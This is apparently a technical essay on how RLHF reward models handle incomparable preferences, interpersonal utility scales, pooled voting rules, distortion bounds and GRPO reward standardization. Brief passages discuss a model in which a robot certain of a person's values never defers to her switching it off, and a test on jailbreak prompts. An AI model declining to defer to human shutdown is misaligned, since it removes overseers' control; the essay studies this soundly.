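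The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Distances also become ranges instead of single numbers. At *w* = 0.3, the two-point version's lead over B is a sixth of its lead over A, and at *w* = 0.5 it is one and a half times its lead over A. A developer can't learn from this annotator which lead is larger.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, proposes building AI systems with several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The system would have a preference only when all the models agreed. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. Wang has not tested the proposal.

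The range of weights needs a source, and its ends seem too precise. In the example, A overtakes B at 1.67 extra points of information, a threshold no annotator would recognize. Allowing every weight from 0 to 1 avoids choosing the ends, but then A could never overtake B, however informative it became, because B would still be kinder. Wang points out that a system that only looks for trade-offs between objectives can't rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake.

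Learning such a set from people requires a form that lets them decline to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulated a person with two utility functions who could keep both options when the functions disagreed. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered the shape of both functions, but each only up to an order-preserving transformation, so even these more informative choices did not fix any distances.

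### Why a forced choice looks like noise

Most annotators have to pick a winner. If an annotator finds answers A and B incomparable and picks at random, A wins half the time. A would also win half the time if the two answers were exactly equal in value, and Bradley-Terry gives A and B the same score in either case.

Benavoli and colleagues work out what happens if a forced annotator settles on a weight for the moment. Let *w* vary from one choice to the next around an average *t*, with standard deviation τ. If *x* leads *y* by Δ₁ on one criterion and Δ₂ on the other, the probability that she picks *x* is approximately

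Φ( [*t*Δ₁ + (1 − *t*)Δ₂] / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The top of the fraction is *x*'s lead at her average weight. The bottom acts as noise, and it is largest when the criteria pull in opposite directions.

Let *t* be 0.4 and τ be 0.1. A leads B by 3 points on information and trails by 2 on kindness, so its lead at the average weight is zero and it wins 50% of the time. If A gains one more point of information, its lead over B is 0.4 and the noise is 0.6, so it wins 75% of the time. The improved A also leads the original A by 0.4, but the noise in that comparison is only 0.1, so it wins almost every time. Because Bradley-Terry computes distances from win rates, it would assign very different distances to these two equal leads.

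A person who makes no mistakes about either criterion therefore looks erratic. Conversely, an annotator with one precise scale may notice an added sentence when she compares the near-copies A+ and A, but overlook its value when she compares A+ with B, an answer in a different style. She would then make all three judgements in the small-improvement argument even though A+ really was better than B. Chang's extra dollop of cream makes it more certain that the improved pie is better than the plain one, but it doesn't rule out an error in comparing pie with sorbet.

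### Testing for a missing rank

A researcher could try to separate these cases by improving A in steps and asking annotators to choose between each version and B. The table shows how often the improved answer would win for three kinds of annotator. The first has a single precise scale on which A and B start out equal, and each added point of information raises her log-odds of choosing A by 1. The second uses the range of weights from 0.3 to 0.5 and tosses a coin whenever weights in that range rank the answers differently. The third settles on a varying weight, as in the model of Benavoli and colleagues.

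| Information added to A | Precise scale with noise | Coin toss when unranked | Varying weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% | 87% |

If annotators see a small gap between the answers but judge it noisily, improving A should steadily raise the share of choices it gets. If they are tossing a coin, improvements should change nothing over some range, after which A's share should jump (or rise more gently, if the edge of the range is vague). A flat stretch is therefore evidence that the answers are unranked, but a steady shift is not evidence that they are ranked, because an annotator whose weight varies produces almost the same percentages as one with a precise scale.

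Asking the same people the question again helps distinguish coin tossing from a mixture of firm but opposite preferences, like those in the snack experiment. People with firm preferences would repeat their answers, while people who toss a coin would reverse theirs about half the time.

The form should also offer both "equally good" and "cannot compare", because a forced choice would hide the difference between them. A rater who finds A and B equal should prefer A after any improvement to it that she notices. A rater who can't compare them should keep saying so through several improvements to A, while still ranking each version of A above the one before.

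Low attention is the most serious confound, because annotators who skim could also produce a flat stretch. With an attention multiplier of 0.1, two extra points of information would raise A's share only from 50% to 55%, and that shift would reach two standard errors only after about 400 choices. As a control, the researcher could reword the original A until it looks as different from A+ as B does, then ask annotators to compare the reworded answer with A+. If they notice the improvement there but it makes no difference against B, inattention is a poor explanation.

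Larger improvements also help, since people are less likely to miss them. The philosopher Andreou has explored a "huge-improvement" version of the argument, but concludes that there seems to be a way around it too.

An annotator may press "Cannot compare" to avoid a long read, or because she knows too little about diabetes. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference, and worries that relying on a few trained experts would make the data unrepresentative. This is a reason not to trust the button alone, but the researcher can check each use of it against the same annotator's answers to the improved versions, which she can give without knowing any philosophy.

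### Do forced choices mislead training?

Wang argues that forced choices make preference data unreliable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after thinking it over. Her choice looks the same in all three cases, so a model trained on it can't learn which case applies. Benavoli and colleagues go further and call current alignment practice "flawed from the start" because it forces people to choose.

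Under their own model, the damage seems more limited. If an annotator's weight varies evenly around 0.4, she picks the answer that is better at 0.4 more than half the time, so the data still show a sensible compromise between information and kindness. But they don't show that other compromises were equally acceptable to her, and the distances are wrong because the noise differs between pairs.

The data become much more misleading if annotators share a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the longer answer when they can't rank two. A reward model would then learn that length is valuable, although annotators used it only to break ties.

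Benavoli and colleagues also connect forced choice to human oversight. In their model, a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the person seems to make errors and the robot is certain of her values, deferring is never its best option. When a rational person can report that options are incomparable, no alternative beats deferring. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because with a partial order there may be several options that nothing beats.

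### Ought to be precise, therefore precise?

In welfare economics, some researchers replace people's inconsistent choices with the consistent preferences they supposedly ought to have, because people without consistent preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) rejects this inference. A defender of single scores could use the same inference to argue that an annotator ought to have an exact exchange rate between two outcomes, and that a reward model corrects her mistakes by supplying one.

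Thoma describes a person choosing a flat. One flat is small but close to nature. A building far from nature but close to work has flats of many sizes, and the person clearly prefers the largest of these to the small flat. Expected utility theory requires an exact size at which she starts to prefer a flat in that building to the small one, but her desires may not determine that size. Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that rationality requires the person to settle on a size. Several sizes would be permissible, though, and until she settles on one, there is no fact about which is truly hers. If she then picks one arbitrarily, without changing what she wants, her welfare may still be indeterminate.

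An analyst who fills in the missing figure therefore adds a judgment of their own. Thoma suspects that economists already do this when they assume that people really prefer the healthier snack or are neutral about risk. Likewise, if a reward model gives the diabetes answers exactly equal scores at a weight of 0.4, the annotator's duty to be consistent can't justify choosing 0.4 over 0.35.

A developer may reply that a reasonable compromise is good enough, since the aim is to build a useful chatbot, not to measure anyone's welfare. Thoma allows for this. Economists can use frameworks that permit indeterminate rankings, or fill the gaps with other values if they do so openly and under democratic control. Either way, they can't present the precise result as simply what people want.

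### Acting without a ranking

A chatbot has to send some answer even when the utility functions in its set rank the answers differently. One rule is to allow any answer that no other answer beats at every weight, but this can allow an answer that is never the best. For example, a third reply that scores 3.4 for information and 5.9 for kindness beats A at a weight of 0.3 and B at 0.5, so neither A nor B beats it at every weight. Yet at every weight, at least one of A and B is better than the third reply. A stricter rule would allow only answers that are best at some weight, which rules out the third reply but still doesn't choose between A and B.

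Picking freely among unranked answers can also lead to a loss over several steps. Suppose a system revises its drafts and accepts any change that isn't worse. It could go from A with one extra point of information to B, because the two are unranked, and then from B to the original A for the same reason. It would end with a draft that is worse than its first one at every weight. To avoid this, it could keep its earlier drafts and reject anything clearly worse than one of them, but then its answer would depend on the order in which it considered the drafts.

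Fixing one weight, such as 0.4, prevents these losses and takes little compute. But the system then treats a trivial improvement as decisive between answers that people can't rank, without any indication that the weight was a choice. Keeping the current answer unless every weight favors a change is more cautious, but it gives an advantage to whichever answer came first.

Tossing a coin is quick and favors nobody. Wang thinks it suits a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not the choice a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's faced between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Ordinary people may be more tolerant of chance, since most participants in experiments on hard comparisons thought a random procedure was appropriate. Wang also considers letting an AI system revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as people sometimes do when they deliberate, but warns that the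 new objectives might conflict with ours and be harder to track.

Leaving the decision to a person avoids imposing a ranking on the two outcomes, but it takes time, and a self-driving car can't hand over control at every difficult moment. People can sometimes decide in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation policies, compared their effects on deaths, travel and regional fairness, and left the choice between the best trade-offs to policymakers. Once they choose a policy, it ranks patients automatically. One candidate policy scored each patient by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital, so choosing it would still have meant accepting an exact exchange rate between urgency and distance.

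## Can scales from different people be added?

A reward model trained on many people's labels weighs one person's gain against another's loss, as a transplant policy does. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a precise cardinal scale, and a change to a chatbot is worth +10 to Ann and −4 to Bob. Adding these gives a gain of 6. But Ann's preferences don't determine the zero or unit of her scale, so her numbers would describe her preferences equally well if they were all divided by 5. The change would then be worth +2 to Ann, and the total would be a loss of 2.

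To add Ann's scores to Bob's, we need to know how many of her points equal one of his, and nothing in either person's preferences shows this. As with prompt offsets, the zeros of their scales don't need to match, because adding 100 to all of Ann's scores raises every version's total equally.

### Arrow, Sen and Harsanyi

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a single complete and transitive group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible set of rankings, put A above B whenever everyone does, rank A against B using only people's rankings of those two, and not simply copy one person.

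Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing the rankings with cardinal scales doesn't help if nobody can compare the scales. Ann's gaps may be large only because her unit is small, so the rule can't use them to weigh her against Bob. If a point for Ann is known to be worth as much as a point for Bob, adding up the points meets Arrow's other conditions, even if nobody can say which of the two is better off. But Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that assuming comparable units sidesteps the question of how such comparisons could be possible.

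John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries, and the group's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights. "Equal weights" has no meaning until someone matches the units of the members' scales, because doubling every number on Ann's scale and halving her weight gives the same group ranking.

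### Normalization as a choice of weights

Developers often try to match the units by dividing each person's numbers by their spread. Suppose the standard deviation of past answers is 10 for Ann and 2 for Bob. The change is then worth +1 to Ann and −2 to Bob, for a total of −1, so the developer should reject it.

This division gives each of Bob's points five times the weight of each of Ann's. The change is worth making only if that ratio is below 2.5. Another common method divides by the number of points between a person's worst and best outcomes, which is 40 for Ann and 20 for Bob.

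| Method | Ann | Bob | Weight of Bob's point relative to Ann's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | +10 | −4 | 1 | +6 |
| Divide by standard deviation | +1 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| Divide by range | +0.25 | −0.20 | 2 | +0.05 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense if Ann and Bob care equally about the answers they rated and Ann just uses bigger numbers, but it is a mistake if the answers matter more to Ann, say because she relies on the chatbot for medical advice and Bob uses it for jokes. Their ratings could be identical in both cases. As with ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the result also depends on the batch of answers. If Bob had rated more varied answers and his standard deviation had been 8, the total would have been +0.5.

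Whitfill and Slocum describe dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation as "without loss", because they prove that two reward functions represent the same preference exactly when

*r*₁(*x*, *y*) = *a* · *r*₂(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*), with *a* positive.

Here *b* is the prompt offset, and *a* must be the same for every prompt. The theorem therefore allows a developer to divide all the prices by one number, but not to divide Ann's by 10 and Bob's by 2 and then fit one reward to both. If a change produces a gain on one prompt that Ann prices at $10 and a loss on another that Bob prices at $4, the original prices favor the change. The rescaled labels are 1 and −2, so training on them rejects it.

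Whitfill and Slocum say they don't need to combine people's preferences because they want only the developer's. The annotators are then estimating the same values, though perhaps on different scales, and dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation could correct for those who quote high or low prices. But random error also increases the standard deviation. Suppose the true differences in a batch have a standard deviation of $3. The prices of an annotator who makes no errors also have a standard deviation of $3, while those of an annotator whose independent errors have a standard deviation of $4 have one of $5. After rescaling, a $3 improvement counts as 1.0 when the first annotator labels it and, on average, as 0.6 when the second does.

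Leaving the prices in dollars means measuring utility in money, which Pivato points out favors the rich, because an extra dollar usually matters less to them. Rescaling removes this advantage, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care.

### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit for comparing people. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a version of this idea from choices alone. They start from Duncan Luce's observation that a coffee drinker can't distinguish a cup with *n* grains of sugar from one with *n* + 1, although she can distinguish no sugar from a spoonful. In Luce's model, she prefers *x* to *y* only if

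*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) > δ,

where δ is her just-noticeable difference, usually the gap that a person detects 75% of the time. The number of noticeable steps between two outcomes then measures the distance between them.

To combine people's scales, Argenziano and Gilboa use an axiom they call Consistency. When two allocations of goods differ only in what one person receives, society prefers one to the other if and only if that person does. If she can't tell the difference, society treats it as too small to matter.

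They also assume that each person's utility is continuous and has no upper or lower limit, and that society has a threshold of its own, δ₀. Consistency then implies that society's utility is

*u*₀(*x*) = *c* + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) · *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

at least among allocations that lie a whole number of noticeable steps apart for each person. Each person's weight is the inverse of her threshold. The reason is that one step for Ann takes society exactly to its own threshold, as does one step for Bob, so the two steps must count equally. If Ann's threshold is 5 points and Bob's is 1, the change to the chatbot gives Ann two steps and costs Bob four, so society should reject it. If Ann's threshold is 2, she gains five steps and society should accept it.

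The rule fits some common moral judgements. For example, it favors giving a disabled driver the closer parking space, because that driver notices every extra 100 meters and another driver may not. But Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the rule can seem outrageous. If a connoisseur and a novice share a fine wine and a cheap one, the connoisseur gets the fine wine because he notices more steps between them. They reply that the novice could learn to appreciate wine, so a model with several periods might give her some of the fine wine early on.

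That reply works only for abilities that people can acquire. It also doesn't explain why someone who notices more differences should have more at stake. A pharmacist might see 30 levels between a correct dose and a dangerous one where a patient sees three, but the patient has more at stake because they will take the medicine.

A similar weighting arises in RLHF if a developer fits Bradley-Terry separately to each annotator and adds the scores. Each person's scores are in units of her own noise, so a 75% win rate always corresponds to a gap of 1.10. The most sensitive participant in the experiment with tilted bars would have six times the weight of the least sensitive. An annotator who read more carefully would have more influence over the result, whether or not she cared more about it.

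### Rough comparisons

A developer may not need exact weights. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's question of whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We can answer that without exact weights. Sen proposed using a range of weights and accepting a comparison only when all of them give the same answer, much as a set of utility functions can represent one undecided person.

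If every reasonable ratio of the weight on Bob's points to the weight on Ann's is between 0.5 and 2, the change to the chatbot is an improvement, because the ratio stays below 2.5. If the reasonable ratios run from 1 to 5, neither version ranks above the other.

Pivato's own model compares combinations of a mind and its physical circumstances. These comparisons agree with each person's ranking of her own circumstances. Between people, the model assumes only that for any situation Ann might be in, Bob could be in one at least as good and another at least as bad. Pivato argues that people already make such comparisons when they remember who they used to be or choose who to become, as someone does when deciding whether to have psychotherapy.

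Rough comparisons are enough to show that preventing one overdose is worth slightly annoying ten other users with a warning. They probably can't show whether one group's preference for detail outweighs another's for brevity.

### The voting rule in pooled training

Pooling binary labels combines people's preferences by a particular rule, even though developers set no explicit weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study labels that depend on something that isn't in the reward model's input, such as who gave them. They assume unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. They prove that Bradley-Terry then ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, they beat the others.

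An invented example with two groups of perfectly consistent annotators shows how this can go wrong.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Bradley-Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average value and beats each of the other responses 60% of the time. But B beats C every time, which raises B's average win rate above A's, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, A would rank first, so the order of A and B depends on C. This breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two responses should depend only on how people rank those two.

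Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can also gain by lying. If everyone in the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would win.

With only two responses, Borda count is simply majority rule, which can also miss the better option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the response's value by 1 point for the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average value rises by 3.2 points, but the response with the information loses 80% of comparisons. If the benefit were only 1 point, the labels would be the same, but including the information would lower average value by 0.6 points. They prove that no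 deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average values from labels like these, however many it has.

They also show that pooling does give the right order if people's deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) instead assumes that the deviations are symmetric about the average. The majority then prefers whichever response has the higher average value, although the standard RLHF fit can still be biased. Symmetry is plausible for matters of taste, since as many people may love a joke as hate it, but it fails for the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to a few people and slightly annoys the rest.

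Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution, using one version of their model, reduced this rate to 13.4% and accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. This helps avoid responses that some annotators would reject. But it would also penalize the Pell Grant information, because the method detects disagreement without showing who has more at stake.

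### Can pairs reveal who disagrees?

A developer who could identify the groups behind the labels could at least weigh them deliberately, but she may not be able to identify them from pairwise labels. Suppose half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50-50. The same splits would result if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B.

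The best compromise differs between these two populations. If everyone values their first choice at 10, their second at 9 and their third at 0, then in the first population B, everyone's second choice, averages 9 and A averages 5. In the second population these averages are reversed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the labels look like those of indifferent annotators even though one response has the highest expected reward.

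Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that pairwise preferences from a mixed group can't identify the types of annotator in it, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. In the example, asking for the best of three would be enough, because nobody in the first population would pick B and nobody in the second would pick A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar argument for collecting three-way feedback for DPO.

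Some apparent disagreement may not come from different types of people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from ties that a forced choice hides. Recording which annotator gave each label would help with both problems. For example, it could distinguish a population in which everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C from one in which everyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B.

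Developers can also ask each person to repeat the same comparison *d* times, estimate her utilities, and average the estimates across people. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) finds that a standard estimate can be too low by an amount proportional to 1/√*d*. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this error, and halving it takes four times as many repeats from each person.

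### How much value can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population where that ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

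They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. A larger β means more consistent choices, and all users share the same β. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited users. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most the square of this number. The table gives both limits.

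| β | Chance of choosing the better response when utilities are 1 and 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Let β be 5, and suppose 19.9% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50-50 (to 99.3%, compared with 62.2%). The second group is about four times as large, so the two groups cancel out and every pair of responses splits evenly. A's average utility is 0.199 and that of every other response is 0.080, but no method can identify A from the labels. With many responses to choose from, any method will almost always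 choose a different one, and A's average utility is about 2.5 times as high.

More consistent annotators make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

RLHF usually requires the policy to stay close to the original model. In some cases this makes it do much worse, with distortion that can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most of the training comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never gives. The policy can only choose between two other responses, which are compared with each other less often. The reward model fits the more common comparisons at the expense of this one, and ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

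Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time, rather than fitting a score to each response. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the best possible guarantee, with or without the constraint. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that Nash learning gives more value to a typical population.

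The bounds also assume that people's utilities can be added. A shared β gives everyone the same just-noticeable difference, (log 3)/β, so maximizing average utility amounts to counting noticeable steps, as Edgeworth proposed. If Ann's β were actually twice Bob's, or if the top of her scale mattered more than the top of his, the average would no longer measure what the developer wants.

### Different answers for different people

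A developer can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving people different answers. If the change to the chatbot is worth +10 to Ann and −4 to Bob, the developer can make it for Ann only, without needing an exchange rate between their scales.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method for doing this with groups that the developer defines in advance. The groups can overlap, so one user might be both a student and a nurse. With enough data, the method achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favorite response and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

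The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person used for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. But the test measures welfare by averaging ratings, so a point from one person counts the same as a point from another.

Members of a group can also disagree, and the developer still has to weigh them against each other. Giving each person her own answers would remove that problem only when the answers affect nobody else. If Ann asks for a persuasive but misleading message to send to Bob, the developer still has to weigh her gain against his loss.

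## When does a wrong scale change what is learned?

A developer who can't tell whether Ann's points are worth the same as Bob's may not need to know. If the developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, the scores only have to rank those responses correctly. The table lists four changes to a set of scores. Each preserves the order of responses to any one prompt, but some can still change the outcome.

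| Use of the scores | Prompt offset | Doubling every score | A different unit for each prompt | One curve for all scores, such as cubing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best response to one prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Keep the top 30% of responses to many prompts | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |
| Maximize average reward, with trade-offs between prompts | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
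| Maximize average reward minus a penalty for drift | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Train on scores standardized within each prompt | Same | Same | Same | Can change |

Keeping the top 30% of responses across all prompts selects the same responses if every reward is cubed, because cubing preserves the order of the whole list. But the rewards must have the same zero and unit across prompts.

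### When order was enough

In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues tested their claim that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. They used existing reward models in place of annotators, treating those models' scores as the truth and adding errors to the labels. They then trained small reward models either with Bradley-Terry or as ordinary classifiers that predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. The classifiers therefore never fit a difference between two scores.

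Each model picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Although the classifiers made no attempt to fit distances, they generally found better responses and were more robust to noisy labels. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotators' errors depended only on the true gap between two responses, so the data contained none of the hidden differences that reversed the order in Xing's example. Sun and colleagues also tested only best-of-500 selection, partly because fine-tuning a language model for every run would have cost too much. Their results therefore don't show whether getting the order right is enough for training.

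### Training with a penalty

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model. For one prompt, the developer maximizes

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where π₀ is the reference model and the probabilities π(*y*) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

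*r*(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β + a constant. The best policy is therefore

π*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

For two responses A and B, the constant cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β).

A prompt offset cancels too, leaving only the reward gap divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 1. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time. Doubling the gap to 2 or lowering β to 0.5 raises this to 88%. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best one will correct a wrong unit without noticing.

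Tuning β can't correct wrong spacing between rewards. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the reward model cubes the true rewards to 8, 1 and 0, the trained model gives the best response 99.9% of the time. Raising β to 7 restores the correct odds between the best response and the second, but the three responses then appear 59%, 22% and 19% of the time, so the worst appears about twice as often as it should.

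A single β also can't correct a unit that varies between prompts. In the earlier example of attention, the fitted gaps are 1 for a medical error and 2 for a style error, but the true gaps are 10 and 2. If the reference model makes each error half the time and β is 1, the trained model makes the medical error 27% of the time and the style error 12%. With the true gaps, it would make the medical error about once in 22,000 answers.

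Distances between rewards matter less as the penalty weakens. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the odds of any other response against the best one also approach zero. In the limit, the model always gives the top response, however small its lead. Raheja and Pochhi call this "preference collapse", because the model then ignores minority preferences. A developer can't simply remove the penalty to avoid the spacing problem, because a weak penalty also leaves the model freer to exploit errors in the reward model.

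### Rewards over many steps

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward do not affect the behavior of an agent that takes a series of actions. The agent moves between states, partly by chance, and gets a reward for each move. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

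Researchers have known since 1999 that potential shaping is always harmless. It assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), with zero for states where the task ends, and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Along any path to the end, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so the totals for all paths from the same start shift by the same amount. For a chatbot that gives one response and stops, the starting state is the prompt, so potential shaping is a prompt offset.

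If the developer only needs the optimal policy, many more changes are harmless. Skalse and colleagues prove that the best actions must stay best, but the others can fall short by any amount. With a single response per prompt, even the losing responses can be ranked in any order. But for agents trained with a bonus for varying their actions (which is equivalent to a penalty for drifting from a uniform reference model), the only harmless changes are potential shaping and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action while keeping its average. Doubling the reward changes what such an agent does, as it does in RLHF with a fixed β.

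In the same framework, a developer with unlimited comparisons and exactly Bradley-Terry noise can learn a reward that gives the right optimal policy, though Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise. Error-free comparisons may not be enough, because they do not determine some choices, such as the one between a safe and a risky answer.

Some rewards are adequate only in the environment where the developer learned them. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the agent's behavior shows only that the action is worth 1 on average. Rewards of 3 for X and −1 for Y fit this behavior, but so do −1 for X and 3 for Y. If X becomes 90% likely after deployment, the action is worth 2.6 under the first pair and −0.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the outcomes differ in the new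 environment, the learned reward can imply any value.

### Standardizing within a group

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the rewards for each prompt. The language model generates a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive rescaled rewards more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

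Subtracting a group's mean reward removes the arbitrary prompt offset, but dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gaps between rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the first group's gaps are ten times as large. In a test on graded rewards, multiplying by a fixed 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

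In groups of two, normalization removes even the spacing between scores. Each score is half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the normalized scores are always 1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the algorithm then learns only from which response won. A developer could collect a price for every improvement and lose all of that information at this step.

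The division also changes which prompts matter most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works this out for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In large groups, GRPO then maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the average success rate, and gives each small improvement in *p* a weight of

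1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt. When rewards are 0 or 1, this multiplies them by 2 at a success rate of 50% and by about 10 at 1% or 99%. An extra percentage point of success on a very hard or very easy prompt then counts five times as much as one on a prompt with a 50% success rate. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division and weights these gains equally.

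Dividing by the spread can also amplify noise when a reward model replaces a right-or-wrong check. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only by small random errors, the division makes those errors as influential as real differences on another prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry style model, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise. In a test on opinion-survey questions, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that the division made no detectable difference in groups of two and gave slightly worse results in groups of four.

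Rescaling rewards can help because, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the language model is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance of those scores. Dividing every score by 10 divides the variance by 100, which makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

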